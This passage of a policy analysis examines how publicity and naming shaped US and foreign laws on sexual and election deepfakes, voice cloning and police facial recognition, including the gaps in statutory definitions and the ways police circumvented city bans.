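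Stories can even backfire when they are meant to win support for a policy rather than donations. Hart and colleagues review experiments in which Americans who saw a story about one poor person supported welfare less than those who saw statistics about poverty. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that narrative messages can also reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. One explanation is that readers blame the person in the story. If so, the problem should be smaller for sexual deepfakes, where someone other than the victim is obviously at fault, but these studies didn't test that.

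*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the most relevant experiment on AI, which involved real legislators. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislative offices, sending each one of six messages at random. Each message contained a story, expert information or, as a control, only background on the think tank, and presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. Schiff and Schiff then recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

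The full paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, reports that stories raised engagement by 34% over the control and expert information raised it by 28%. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 control offices had responded, about 134 of every 1,000 would have responded to a story and 128 to expert information. The two researchers concluded that stories and expert information worked equally well.

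This supports the mechanism less than it first appears to. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police arrested after a false facial recognition match, but another was about competition between the United States and China, which has no individual victim. Messages about ethics did no better than messages about competition. Every email was about AI, so the experiment couldn't test whether a catchier name would have helped. It also measured clicks on links, not votes for bills.

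Research suggests that legislators look to their colleagues when choosing positions. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes a study which found that when legislators join a new committee mid-term, the colleagues they usually cosponsor bills with start voting with them more often on that committee's subjects. Once a bill exists, a trusted sponsor may therefore matter more than a moving story, and vivid cases might mainly affect which bills legislators write. That would fit the 2026 figures for companion chatbots, which show a jump in the number of bills but an ordinary passage rate. It would not explain why deepfake bills passed so much more often than other AI bills.

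### What should the AI histories show?

If the mechanism is right, the histories of deepfakes, facial recognition and chatbots should have several features:

- **Timing.** The press should have used a common term before the first bills appeared, and bills should follow well-publicised cases more closely than they follow measured increases in harm.
- **Coverage.** The first laws should fit the cases that made the news and miss less famous versions of the same harm, as early stalking laws did.
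- **Spread.** States without a well-known case of their own should adopt the same term and similar text. If the states that move first are instead the ones with an old statute they can easily amend, ease of drafting is the better explanation.
- **Bills and votes.** Publicity should increase the number of bills more than the share that pass.
- **Names.** Harms that are equally serious and equally well publicised, but have no agreed name, should attract fewer bills. Only this prediction separates naming from vividness, and it is the hardest to test, because a problem that gets enough publicity usually acquires a name.

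## How did deepfakes come to be regulated, and what do the laws leave out?

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of a Reddit user, "deepfakes", who in late 2017 posted pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of celebrities. Rothman (2026), in *Reframing Deepfakes*, thinks the name probably combines "fake" with "deep learning", the AI technique behind the software. Journalists reported on the videos that December, and in February 2018 Reddit banned the forum that had formed around them, which had more than 90,000 subscribers. Many subscribers moved to MrDeepFakes, a site that hosted such videos and taught people to make them, according to Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*.

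The press therefore had a word for the problem more than a year before any state had a law on it, as the naming explanation predicts. Virginia, Texas and California passed the first laws in 2019. Virginia extended its offence of distributing intimate images to cover fabricated ones. Texas made it a crime to publish a deceptive fake video shortly before an election in order to influence the result. California created a right to sue over sexual deepfakes and restricted deceptive videos of candidates.

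The best-known fake of 2019 was a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, that someone had slowed down to make her sound drunk. It spread widely in May, and California's election law followed in October. The video was not a deepfake. Mohlin (2025), in *Synthetic Images, Authentic Harms*, calls such videos "shallowfakes" or "cheapfakes" because people make them with ordinary editing software. Virginia had passed its amendment before the Pelosi video, and the ease of extending an old offence explains that amendment at least as well as any famous case does.

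States without such an amendment had a gap in their laws. Between 2019 and 2021, more than a dozen women in New York found explicit videos of themselves online that showed things they had never done. A former classmate, Patrick Carey, had put their faces on pornographic videos and posted them with the women's names, addresses and phone numbers. Mohlin explains that New York had no statute against this when the victim was an adult. Prosecutors could charge Carey under the law on child sexual abuse material only because they found one video of a victim who had been underage.

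### How did Congress get involved?

Early face-swapping software took skill and many photographs. By 2023 anyone could use a website or app to make a sexual fake from a single photo in minutes. CAID links the rise in state bills that year to the release of such tools.

Two events then brought the issue to Congress. In autumn 2023, a student at a Texas high school made fake nude images of classmates, including 14-year-old Elliston Berry, whose family spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove them. In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift drew more than 45 million views on X. Within days, senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act about six months later.

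Cruz's bill became law in May 2025. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal duty, sent warning letters to a dozen websites that month, Newsroom America (2026) reports.

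The duty starts only when someone reports an image, so it doesn't help with images the victim hasn't found. It may also be hard to enforce. Rothman notes that a federal district court in Texas has suggested that Section 230, a 1996 law that protects platforms from liability for what users post, blocks platform liability here too. Other courts may disagree.

The DEFIANCE Act has made less progress. Under the current version, summarised in Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a victim could claim $150,000 from someone who knowingly made or shared a sexual deepfake without consent, or $250,000 if the deepfake was tied to assault, stalking or harassment. The Senate passed the original bill in July 2024, but the House did not. According to The Lobby News' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, the Senate passed the new version by unanimous consent on January 13, 2026. This was days after X restricted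 its chatbot Grok, which people had been using to undress women in photographs.

The House had still not voted in mid-November, when Paris Hilton returned to Washington to campaign for the bill (CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill*, 2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, its House sponsor, blames the delay on her name being on it, according to DeFrank's *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* (2026). She is not a neutral observer, but even a bill with a familiar name, famous victims and no objection from any senator can fail because House leaders don't schedule a vote. Fight for the Future warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start again if the House doesn't vote before Congress adjourns.

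### Which fakes do the definitions miss?

Mohlin lists 22 states that have made sexual deepfakes a crime, and only four of them (Delaware, Louisiana, Minnesota and Texas) use "deepfake" or "deep fake" in the statute. The name may have helped the bills get attention, but most of the laws describe what they ban without using it, and small differences in wording determine which fakes are illegal.

| Law | Key words | A fake it may not cover |
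|---|---|---|
| Virginia, sexual images | "a person whose image was used in creating, adapting, or modifying" the picture | A likeness from a model that never processed a photo of the victim |
| New York, sexual images | made with a picture "of a person other than the person depicted", or with one that a computer generated | A picture spliced together entirely from the victim's own photos |
| California, criminal law on sexual images | "would cause a reasonable person to believe the image is an authentic image" | A crude or absurd fake, or one with a label saying it is fake |
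| Texas, elections | "a video, created with the intent to deceive" | A candidate's cloned voice in a phone call |

Virginia's definition requires a picture of the victim, while New York's requires a picture of somebody else or a computer-generated one. An ordinary face swap uses both, so it is illegal in both states, but the difference matters for newer methods. The makers of the Taylor Swift images probably typed descriptions into Microsoft's image generator without uploading a photo. Mohlin treats a picture in a model's training data as one "used" to make the fake, which would bring most current images under Virginia's law. But a future model might produce a recognisable likeness from a description without having been trained on any pictures of the victim.

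The wording of California's criminal law makes it harder to prosecute someone over a fake that fools no one. Many of the Swift images showed her in implausible settings, and few viewers can have thought they were real. A Californian victim of similar images might still sue, because the state's civil law doesn't require the fake to fool anyone. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has a similar weakness, because it covers only fakes "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction". Mohlin thinks a label saying "this is fake" would probably be a defence under the Act. Its drafters copied their definition from the DEFIANCE Act but left out the sentence that rules out this defence.

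Texas originally defined sexual deepfakes the same way it defined election deepfakes. The definition left out still images, even though apps that "undress" people in photographs were already common. It was also too broad, and Mohlin points out that it would have covered a 2016 Kanye West music video with nude wax models of celebrities, which is not a deepfake. Texas has since rewritten the definition.

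Some states also require a motive. According to Williams (2024), in *US States Struggle to Define “Deepfakes” and Related Terms*, Hawaii's law applies only to someone who intends to substantially harm the victim or take revenge. Someone who makes sexual images of a celebrity they admire could say they meant no harm, and Williams notes that many deepfake makers do say this.

### Is it better to define the harm?

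To address these gaps, Mohlin proposes defining the offence by what the image shows. Florida and Minnesota already do this. Their laws cover realistic images that show an identifiable person with someone else's nude body or a computer-generated one, or in a sexual act that never happened. The laws apply regardless of which software made the image or what went into it.

Definitions that specify how a deepfake is made tend to be too narrow or too broad. Delaware's definition mentions "generative adversarial network techniques or other digital technology". Generative adversarial networks, in which one program makes fakes and another tries to spot them, were once the usual way to make deepfakes, but most image generators now work differently. Courts often interpret a general phrase by the specific words beside it, so a judge might decide that "other digital technology" covers only similar AI,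 not Photoshop. Indiana avoids this problem by covering anything made with digital editing tools, but its wording would also cover a digitally drawn version of a 1984 cartoon of Henry Kissinger having sex with the globe.

The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against image-based abuse, objects to the word "deepfake". Its director, Mary Anne Franks, advises lawmakers to use terms that describe the harm instead of terms that abusers invented. The group prefers "sexually explicit digital forgeries". Williams found no state law that used that phrase in 2024, although federal bills had adopted it.

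Rothman also wants definitions that work for any technology, but would organise the law around whether the person depicted agreed and whether the fake deceives the public. An actor may sign a contract that lets a studio create replicas of them for years without asking again. A law that requires only legal permission would allow a replica that the actor has never seen and that viewers think is real.

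Rothman also suggests that the newness of the word may explain why people calling for new laws overlook old ones. Almost every state already lets people sue over unauthorised uses of their name, face or voice, under rules that date from the early 1900s and don't depend on the technology. This complicates the naming explanation, because a new word may lead to new laws partly by making an old problem look new. But the old rules have limits. Damages can be hard to prove, some states cover only commercial uses, and New York's prosecutors couldn't use the rules to charge Carey.

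Defining the harm seems clearly better for sexual images, but courts will still have to decide how realistic an image must be. This approach also leaves open whether the law should apply only to the person who made the image or also to the companies whose tools they used.

### Grok and the companies behind the images

In late December 2025 people on X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or undressed. Grok posted the results as public replies. At one point it was producing more than 6,700 such images an hour, and some showed children. On January 9 X limited the feature to paying subscribers, but journalists found that anyone could still use it through Grok's website and app.

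Police have since arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, and victims are suing xAI (Masnick, 2026, *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*). Grok is a general-purpose chatbot that could do many things besides undress people in images, unlike the single-purpose "nudify" apps that campaigners had worried about.

Several governments responded with bans on nudification tools, but some of the plans were older than the scandal. The British government had announced its ban in December 2025, before the story became major news, and in January ministers promised to add it to a crime bill already in Parliament. In the European Union, the European Parliament and the national governments backed a ban in 2026 as part of a package of amendments to the AI Act. Minnesota's bill dated from 2025 and passed in May 2026. As with the Superfund law after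 Love Canal, the publicity seems to have sped up existing proposals.

Minnesota's law forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting people use it to "nudify" an image. xAI sued in July to block it. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) has no sympathy for xAI but considers the law far too broad and probably unconstitutional.

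Laws like Minnesota's are rare. Ding and colleagues divided the technologies behind AI-made intimate images into 11 categories, then read the TAKE IT DOWN Act and 63 state laws to see which categories the laws covered. Only five of the 63 state laws explicitly dealt with technology companies or tools. The rest targeted individuals who make, request or share the images. The table adds Minnesota's law, which passed just as the count ended.

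| Role | Technologies | Laws that reach them |
|---|---|---|
| Making images | Training data, AI models, apps and chatbots | Tennessee, Arkansas, Texas, Minnesota |
| Sharing them | Social media and other websites | TAKE IT DOWN Act, California, New York |
| Finding tools and images | Deepfake forums, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores | None |
| Infrastructure | Sites that host AI models, web hosting and login services | None |
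| Payment | Card companies and other payment processors | None |

The laws demand even less of AI companies than this suggests. The Texas law, for example, punishes individuals who create intimate deepfakes and exempts some developers of publicly available AI software.

Tennessee and Arkansas both regulate the tools used to make the images, but Arkansas's law could reach more of them. Tennessee prohibits technology "designed for the purpose" of making the images, which covers a nudify app but probably not a general-purpose chatbot like Grok, because nobody designed it mainly for that. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the developer of a tool that somebody used to make the images, if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards, so its law could cover both. A law can therefore start from a named application and still reach a general-purpose model, if it bases liability on how people used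 the model and what the company did to prevent that use.

Companies in the bottom three rows can do a lot without a legislature asking them to. MrDeepFakes, which had more than 650,000 users, shut down in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in photos, and both companies removed dozens of them after press reports. Attorneys general from 47 states have written to search engines and payment companies asking for similar action. But pressure on one company can just move the problem elsewhere. When Civitai, a site for sharing AI models, banned models that imitate real people, its users copied more than 5,000 of them to another site.

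### Why have election laws done worse in court?

Sexual and election deepfakes do different kinds of harm. A sexual deepfake harms the person in it even if every viewer knows it is fake. An election deepfake works by fooling voters, so it makes sense for election laws to cover only fakes that a reasonable person would believe. Mohlin criticises California and Alabama for using almost the same realism test in both kinds of law, since the test suits election deepfakes much better.

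States have regulated election deepfakes in two main ways. Colorado, Oregon and Wisconsin require political advertisements to disclose AI-generated content, while South Dakota restricts the deepfakes themselves in the period before an election. CAID reports that disclosure bills have passed more consistently than restrictions.

Bans on election deepfakes are open to challenge under the First Amendment, which protects political speech, including satire and many false statements, more strongly than almost any other kind. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement that used a clone of her voice. California Governor Gavin Newsom said such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed a law against deceptive election deepfakes. Kohls sued, and a federal judge blocked most of the law within weeks and struck it down in August 2025. The judge also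 struck down a companion law on platforms because it conflicted with Section 230. Hawaii's election deepfake law has also failed in court.

Laws on intimate images are easier to defend because they protect a private person and barely restrict public debate. In 2021 Texas's highest criminal court upheld the state's law on sharing real intimate images, after interpreting it to apply only to people who knew there was no consent or were reckless about it. The ruling suggests that a sexual deepfake law with a similar requirement has a good chance of being upheld, though the case was not about deepfakes.

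The threat that election laws were meant to stop has also been smaller than many people expected. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, reviewed incidents from the 2024 elections in the United States, India, Indonesia, Britain and the European Union, and found no documented case of a deepfake video deciding a result. Journalists and ordinary users caught most of the fakes. This doesn't rule out smaller effects, because what changes votes is hard to measure. The fakes most likely to have mattered were audio. Shortly before Slovakia's 2023 election, for example, a fake recording of a party leader spread while the media could not report on the campaign.

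### Voices, fraud and the wrong detectors

Raza argues that researchers, too, have prepared for the wrong threat. Of 389 papers from 2017 to 2025 that each focused on detecting a specific kind of deepfake, 71% covered faked video of public figures. Another 28.5% covered audio, but almost all of those tested pre-recorded speech, which is little help to someone listening to a scammer on the phone. One paper focused on sexual images of private people, and none tried to detect fakes during a live call. The search covered computer security conferences thinly, so the true imbalance may be somewhat smaller.

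Meanwhile, harm from deepfakes grew elsewhere. The Internet Watch Foundation identified 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Sexual deepfakes affected more than 500 schools in South Korea in 2024. That year, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was fake. More ordinary scams use a cloned voice to convince people that a relative is in trouble.

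Raza blames this partly on salience, since a fake video of a president gets far more coverage than a scam call. But researchers also had practical reasons, because they can freely share collections of celebrity face swaps and test new detectors on them, whereas sharing a collection of abuse images would be illegal or unethical. Legislators didn't face that obstacle, and they passed many laws on sexual deepfakes of private people. If salience had affected both groups in the same way, legislators would presumably have neglected those victims too.

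Voice cloning fits the naming explanation better, because most sexual deepfake laws and the TAKE IT DOWN Act cover only visual material. But older law fills some of the gap. Fraud is illegal whether or not the scammer clones a voice, and the harder problem with scam calls is probably finding the caller. In January 2024, a political consultant sent New Hampshire voters robocalls with a clone of Joe Biden's voice. The Federal Communications Commission then ruled that a 1991 law on robocalls already applied to AI voices. In 2025, a federal court in New York let voice actors proceed with a claim under the state's old privacy statute over clones of their voices. The FTC is also considering changes to its rule on impersonation scams.

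The main federal bill on voices, the NO FAKES Act, would give everyone a property right in their voice and appearance and require platforms to remove replicas that the person hadn't licensed. It borrows from Tennessee's ELVIS Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). More than 16,000 people signed an open letter of support from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and YouTube and TikTok also back the bill. NetChoice, a technology industry group, warns that platforms facing penalties of up to $750,000 would remove lawful material, and several senators want stronger protection for free speech.

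Rothman objects that the bill does nothing to stop replicas that deceive the public, and might encourage them by creating a market for licences. Like Tennessee's law on nudification tools, the bill also targets products "primarily designed" to make unauthorised replicas, so it would leave out most general-purpose models.

### Would another name have led to broader rules?

China regulated a wider set of technologies, which it called "deep synthesis". Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, traced the term to Tencent, the owner of WeChat, which promoted it as a neutral alternative to "deepfake". The government adopted it for rules that took effect in January 2023. The rules cover the use of deep learning and similar methods to produce text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, so they apply to face swaps and also to chatbot text, which American deepfake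 laws don't cover.

The name may not explain why China's rules are broad, even though "synthesis" describes a capability and "fake" describes a misuse. The Chinese government already controlled online information closely and might have written broad rules under any name. Drafters can also broaden a narrow term, as the EU's AI Act does by extending "deep fake" to objects, places and events. Even with the broad term in place, Chinese regulators wrote a separate set of rules for generative AI after ChatGPT became popular. Those rules took effect in August 2023.

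## What did bans on facial recognition cover, and what happened next?

Facial recognition software converts a face into numbers and compares them with stored faces, to confirm that someone is who they claim to be or to find out who they are. American law on it began well before the public paid much attention. In 2008 Illinois passed a law requiring companies to inform people in writing and get their consent before collecting data such as fingerprints and face scans. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Illinois, a civil rights group, led the effort, according to its *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)* (2025).

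Illinois passed its biometric privacy law after Pay By Touch, which let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, shut down in March 2008. The company had raised $340 million and signed up millions of people. Drinker Biddle (2019), a law firm, calls its rise and fall the catalyst for the law, and the findings in the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* name the company. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously. Legislative records show no floor debate in either, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Court rulings supercharge Illinois’ strongest-in-nation biometric*.

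So an organised group and one bankruptcy were enough to get a law on biometric data passed, even without a famous problem. The law has had large effects because individuals can sue under it. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case about its automatic photo tagging. But the law doesn't limit the police, because it covers only private entities and excludes state and local government agencies.

### How did the city bans start?

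Campaigners against police use of facial recognition cited studies of its errors. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three companies' software for guessing a person's gender from a photo. The programs were wrong for up to 35% of darker-skinned women and less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Guessing gender is a different task from identifying someone, but a federal study in December 2019 found a similar problem in identification software. Many programs produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Black and Asian faces than for white ones.

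On May 14, 2019, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–1 for the first ban by an American city on government use of facial recognition, according to Engadget's *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition* (2019). Speakers at an earlier hearing had cited audits showing errors on women and people of colour, VentureBeat (2019) reports, and others feared that immigration agents would misuse the technology. The city's police said they weren't using facial recognition at the time, according to The Register (2019), so the ban didn't require them to stop any existing use.

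The first known wrongful arrest involving the software came to light more than a year later, in June 2020, when the *New York Times* reported that Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a false match. The story appeared a month after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. Austin passed its ban that June, in a resolution that also restricted tear gas, chokeholds and no-knock warrants (MacMillan 2024, *Washington Post*). Activists there had discussed many of these reforms for years. In Minneapolis, an interviewee told Vice that a surveillance ordinance would have been much harder to sell to the average white resident before that summer.

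This looks like Birkland's account of focusing events, in which a disaster helps groups that already have a policy ready, except that the event that helped the bans most was a killing unrelated to facial recognition. A vivid case of one problem can evidently lead to laws on another if the same people campaign on both.

In June 2020, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon paused police use of its software for a year (later extended indefinitely), and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law. These promises didn't bind specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI, which searches billions of images copied from social media and other websites.

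Most bans applied only to government. In September 2020, Portland, Oregon, also banned facial recognition in private businesses open to the public. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) reports that Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying the city, which it had never lobbied before, and that a local business group asked for exceptions for banks, hotels, shops and amusement parks.

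### What did San Francisco's ban leave out?

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 107-19* (2019) defines face recognition technology as an "automated or semi-automated process that assists in identifying or verifying" someone "based on an individual's face". City departments may not use it, or any information obtained from it. Without the restriction on information, police could ask another agency to run the search. The definition isn't limited to specialised software, so it should also cover a general-purpose model that an officer asks to identify someone from their face.

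The ordinance still leaves out a good deal:

- **Other ways to recognise people.** Software that works from someone's gait, voice or iris counts as "surveillance technology", which departments can use if the Board approves a policy for it.
- **Other users.** Businesses and federal agencies can use facial recognition in the city. The district attorney and the sheriff can exempt themselves by certifying that an investigation requires it.
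- **Unrequested matches.** A department that receives a match without asking for one doesn't break the law, provided it records this in an annual report.

San Francisco's definition of facial recognition was too broad in one respect. The word "verifying" covered phones that unlock by face recognition, though nobody was campaigning against those. In December 2019 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors passed *Ordinance No. 286-19*, which let city departments keep such devices if they didn't use the feature and couldn't delete it.

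San Francisco's voters loosened the general rules on surveillance technology in March 2024, but the specific ban on facial recognition survived. Under the amended code of the City and County of San Francisco (2019), police can use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy to the Board, and can keep using it after that unless the Board rejects the policy. The police might therefore be able to try gait recognition for a year without a vote, but not facial recognition.

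### Which bans did lawmakers reverse?

Virginia approved a ban on local police use in 2021 and ended it in July 2022. New Orleans passed its ban in 2020, after the police admitted that they had hidden their use of the technology for years, according to the privacy group EPIC (2022). The city council reversed the ban in July 2022. The votes were 6–1 for the ban and 4–2 for the reversal, according to CPO Magazine. Officers can now ask a superior for permission to use facial recognition in violent crime investigations (Metz, *First, they banned facial recognition. Now they're not so sure*).

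New Orleans cited crime as its reason for backing off its ban on facial recognition. Homicide reports in the city had risen 67% over two years compared with the previous two, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022). By mid-2022 the city had the highest murder rate in the country. The article also mentions increased lobbying by developers of the software.

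Both places still restrict facial recognition. Virginia requires accuracy testing and prohibits arrests based solely on a match. New Orleans bans facial recognition as a "surveillance tool". The original New Orleans ordinance was broader than San Francisco's because it banned "characteristic tracking software" as well as face searches. Despite that breadth, the council loosened the ban in 2022 and lifted limits on other surveillance tools in the same vote.

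California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired in January 2023, and legislators have not replaced it, according to *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (Laperruque, 2025).

### How did police get around the bans?

The easiest way for police to get around a ban is to ask someone else to run the search. The Markup examined 17 bans in January 2021, and in six of those cities officials acknowledged that police could still get facial recognition results from outside the department. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts databases and programs run by other government bodies. A council member who voted for the ordinance called it "window dressing".

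The bans in San Francisco and Austin also covered information obtained from facial recognition, to stop police from having outside agencies run searches for them. Police in both cities asked anyway. According to MacMillan, San Francisco officers made at least five requests to outside agencies in 2020 and 2021, none of which produced a match. The department said the requests broke the ordinance, but the city did not penalize it. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports six admitted breaches.

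Austin police received the results of at least 13 searches from Leander, a suburb whose police had access to Clearview facial recognition. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers explicitly asked for a search at least six times. In at least seven other cases, Leander sent results without a clear request. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin detectives passed his name around.

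These numbers are small compared with New York's, where police face no ban and ran more than 22,000 facial recognition searches between 2016 and 2019, according to Ban the Scan's campaign page, *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*. The comparison is imperfect because New York is a much larger city and the San Francisco and Austin figures include only recorded searches. San Francisco's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, believes officers also circulated photos of suspects in the hope that another agency would run a search, which the department denies. Even so, the gap is so large that the bans probably reduced searches.

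New Orleans has had a bigger problem since its reversal. Project NOLA, a private organisation run by a former officer, operates about 5,000 cameras. The newer ones can recognise faces and alert police when someone on a watch list walks past. According to *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026), police used the system secretly for two years, and it played a role in dozens of arrests. They supposedly paused the arrangement in spring 2025, but emails show officers still sending photos to Project NOLA that November. When a researcher complained, the department replied that sending a photo didn't count as "use" of facial recognition.

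#### Following people without their faces

Another way around a ban is to use a tool that its definition of facial recognition doesn't cover. Veritone, a video analytics company, sells a program called Track that finds people in recorded footage by body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories. It can also build a timeline of a person's movements across different cameras. Veritone's chief executive said the idea came from asking what to do "if we're not allowed to track people's faces", according to MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police* (2025).

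Track had 400 customers in May 2025, including police departments and universities, and federal prosecutors had begun using it in August 2024. The article says nobody knows whether police use Track in places where face searches are illegal, although its full headline says they are using it to "skirt" bans. The evidence shows that Track would work as a substitute and that the company designed it partly for this purpose, but it doesn't yet show that a police department switched to it because of a ban.

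Whether Track defeats the purpose of a ban depends on why the city passed it. If the city wanted to stop police from reconstructing anyone's movements, Track still lets them do much the same thing. But if the concern was software misidentifying Black people, a tool that searches for a red backpack raises a different accuracy question, which would need its own tests. San Francisco's findings mention both racial injustice and "continuous government monitoring", but the city defined its ban by technique. Utah's wider definition covers software that establishes someone's identity or location from their "physical attributes", which probably includes gait and body shape but not a coat.

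### Wrongful arrests and the rules that followed

By May 2024, at least seven Americans, six of them Black, had sued over wrongful arrests involving facial recognition. The ACLU had counted more than a dozen such arrests by April 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* that the ACLU filed two more lawsuits that year, in Maryland and Florida.

The true number is hard to know because police rarely mention the software in their reports. Miami police wrote only that they had identified protesters through "investigative means". Many departments forbid arrests based on a match alone, but officers often make them anyway, according to Fortune (2025). This concealment matters for an explanation that relies on vivid cases, because a victim of a sexual deepfake can usually see what happened once she finds the image, whereas someone arrested after a false match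 may never learn that software was involved.

The software typically returns a list of similar faces, and an officer picks one. If the officer then shows that photo to a witness, the witness may choose it because it resembles the culprit. A rule against arrests based "solely" on a match doesn't prevent an arrest in this situation, since the witness's choice counts as extra evidence. Williams's 2024 settlement with Detroit addresses this more directly. Police there must find other evidence before putting someone in a photo lineup, use a different photo from the one the software returned, and not tell the witness about the match.

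States have mostly chosen conditions like these over bans. Laperruque counts 15 states with limits on police use at the end of 2024, up from 12 in 2022:

| Rule for police | States |
|---|---|
| Warrant, court order or probable cause | Maine, Massachusetts, Montana, Utah |
| Only for serious crimes | Illinois, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Utah, Vermont |
| Defendants must be told | Colorado, Maryland, Montana, New Jersey, Washington |
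| Testing or accuracy standards | Colorado, Virginia |
| No arrest based solely on a match | Alabama, Colorado, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Virginia, Washington |

The other states among the 15 have weaker limits, mostly on body cameras. The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) counts only 13 states, but it probably uses a narrower definition. New Jersey's rule, for example, comes from a court decision, not a statute.

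Rules for businesses have spread further. By August 2025, 23 states had restricted the mass collection of biometric data, according to Michigan Public's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void* (2025). Some of the newest rules are mild. Connecticut, for example, now requires businesses that use facial recognition to post a sign at the entrance, according to Recording Law's *Connecticut Requires Facial-Recognition Signs (PA 26-64)* (2026).

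### Federal agents and the European Union

City and state bans on facial recognition by local police don't bind federal immigration agents, who have become some of the most visible users of the technology. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the border agency use an app called Mobile Fortify to scan faces on the street. The app draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). People can't refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photos for 15 years, even those of citizens. Illinois and Chicago alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that ICE had used the app more than 100,000 times, according to Vanderbilt Law School.

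ICE also plans to give a second app to local police, potentially in more than a thousand agencies, according to *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026). Federal law doesn't specifically restrict any of this. In September 2026 Democrats in Congress reintroduced a bill that would stop federal agencies from acquiring the technology and make some grants to states depend on matching bans.

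The European Union has a binding limit, but it covers a narrower use. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions: searching for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, national law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority normally has to approve it in advance.

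"Biometric identification" includes recognising people by gait or voice, so police can't avoid the prohibition by using those instead of faces. Tracking someone by their clothes probably falls outside it. More importantly, the prohibition doesn't apply to searches of recorded images, which is mostly how American police use facial recognition. The Act classifies systems for those searches as high-risk, so it regulates them but doesn't ban them. It separately prohibits building face databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet, as Clearview does.

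### Why did the bans stop spreading?

The Markup examined 17 bans in January 2021. By May 2024, the Security Industry Association counted bans in only 21 cities and counties, plus Vermont, according to MacMillan. The two lists may not match exactly, but most of the bans seem to date from before 2021. Throughout this period, facial recognition had a familiar name, published error rates and named victims, and wrongful arrests kept coming to light. The slowdown suggests that these were not enough to keep the bans spreading.

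Crime and police support may have outweighed the case for the bans. New Orleans fits this explanation well. Police and prosecutors want to use facial recognition, while hardly anyone lobbies for the right to make sexual deepfakes of strangers. Polls cited by Vice also found that around half of Americans trusted police with the technology. Supporters also had vivid examples, such as its use by police and amateurs to identify rioters after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The governor of Massachusetts cited the riot as a reason to keep the tool. Maine's strict law, by contrast, passed unanimously after its sponsor negotiated a compromise with the state police, according to the ACLU of Maine.

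But crime can't be the whole explanation. Boston, San Francisco, Portland and Minneapolis kept their bans while murders rose, and murders have fallen sharply across the country since 2022 without a new wave of bans.

The other reading is that attention moved on. The bans of 2020 depended heavily on a national argument about policing, which then faded. California's legislators let a law expire. More recently, local debates have turned to cameras that read licence plates. Washington State restricted those in March 2026 because of fears that immigration agents were using the data (Goldstein-Street, *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras*, 2026). In September a Maui council committee advanced a bill on plate readers 7–1 but postponed one on facial recognition (Maui Now, *Maui Council panel advances license plate reader bill*, 2026). San Francisco banned facial recognition when its police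 weren't using it, so the fact that Maui's police don't use it yet may not explain the delay.

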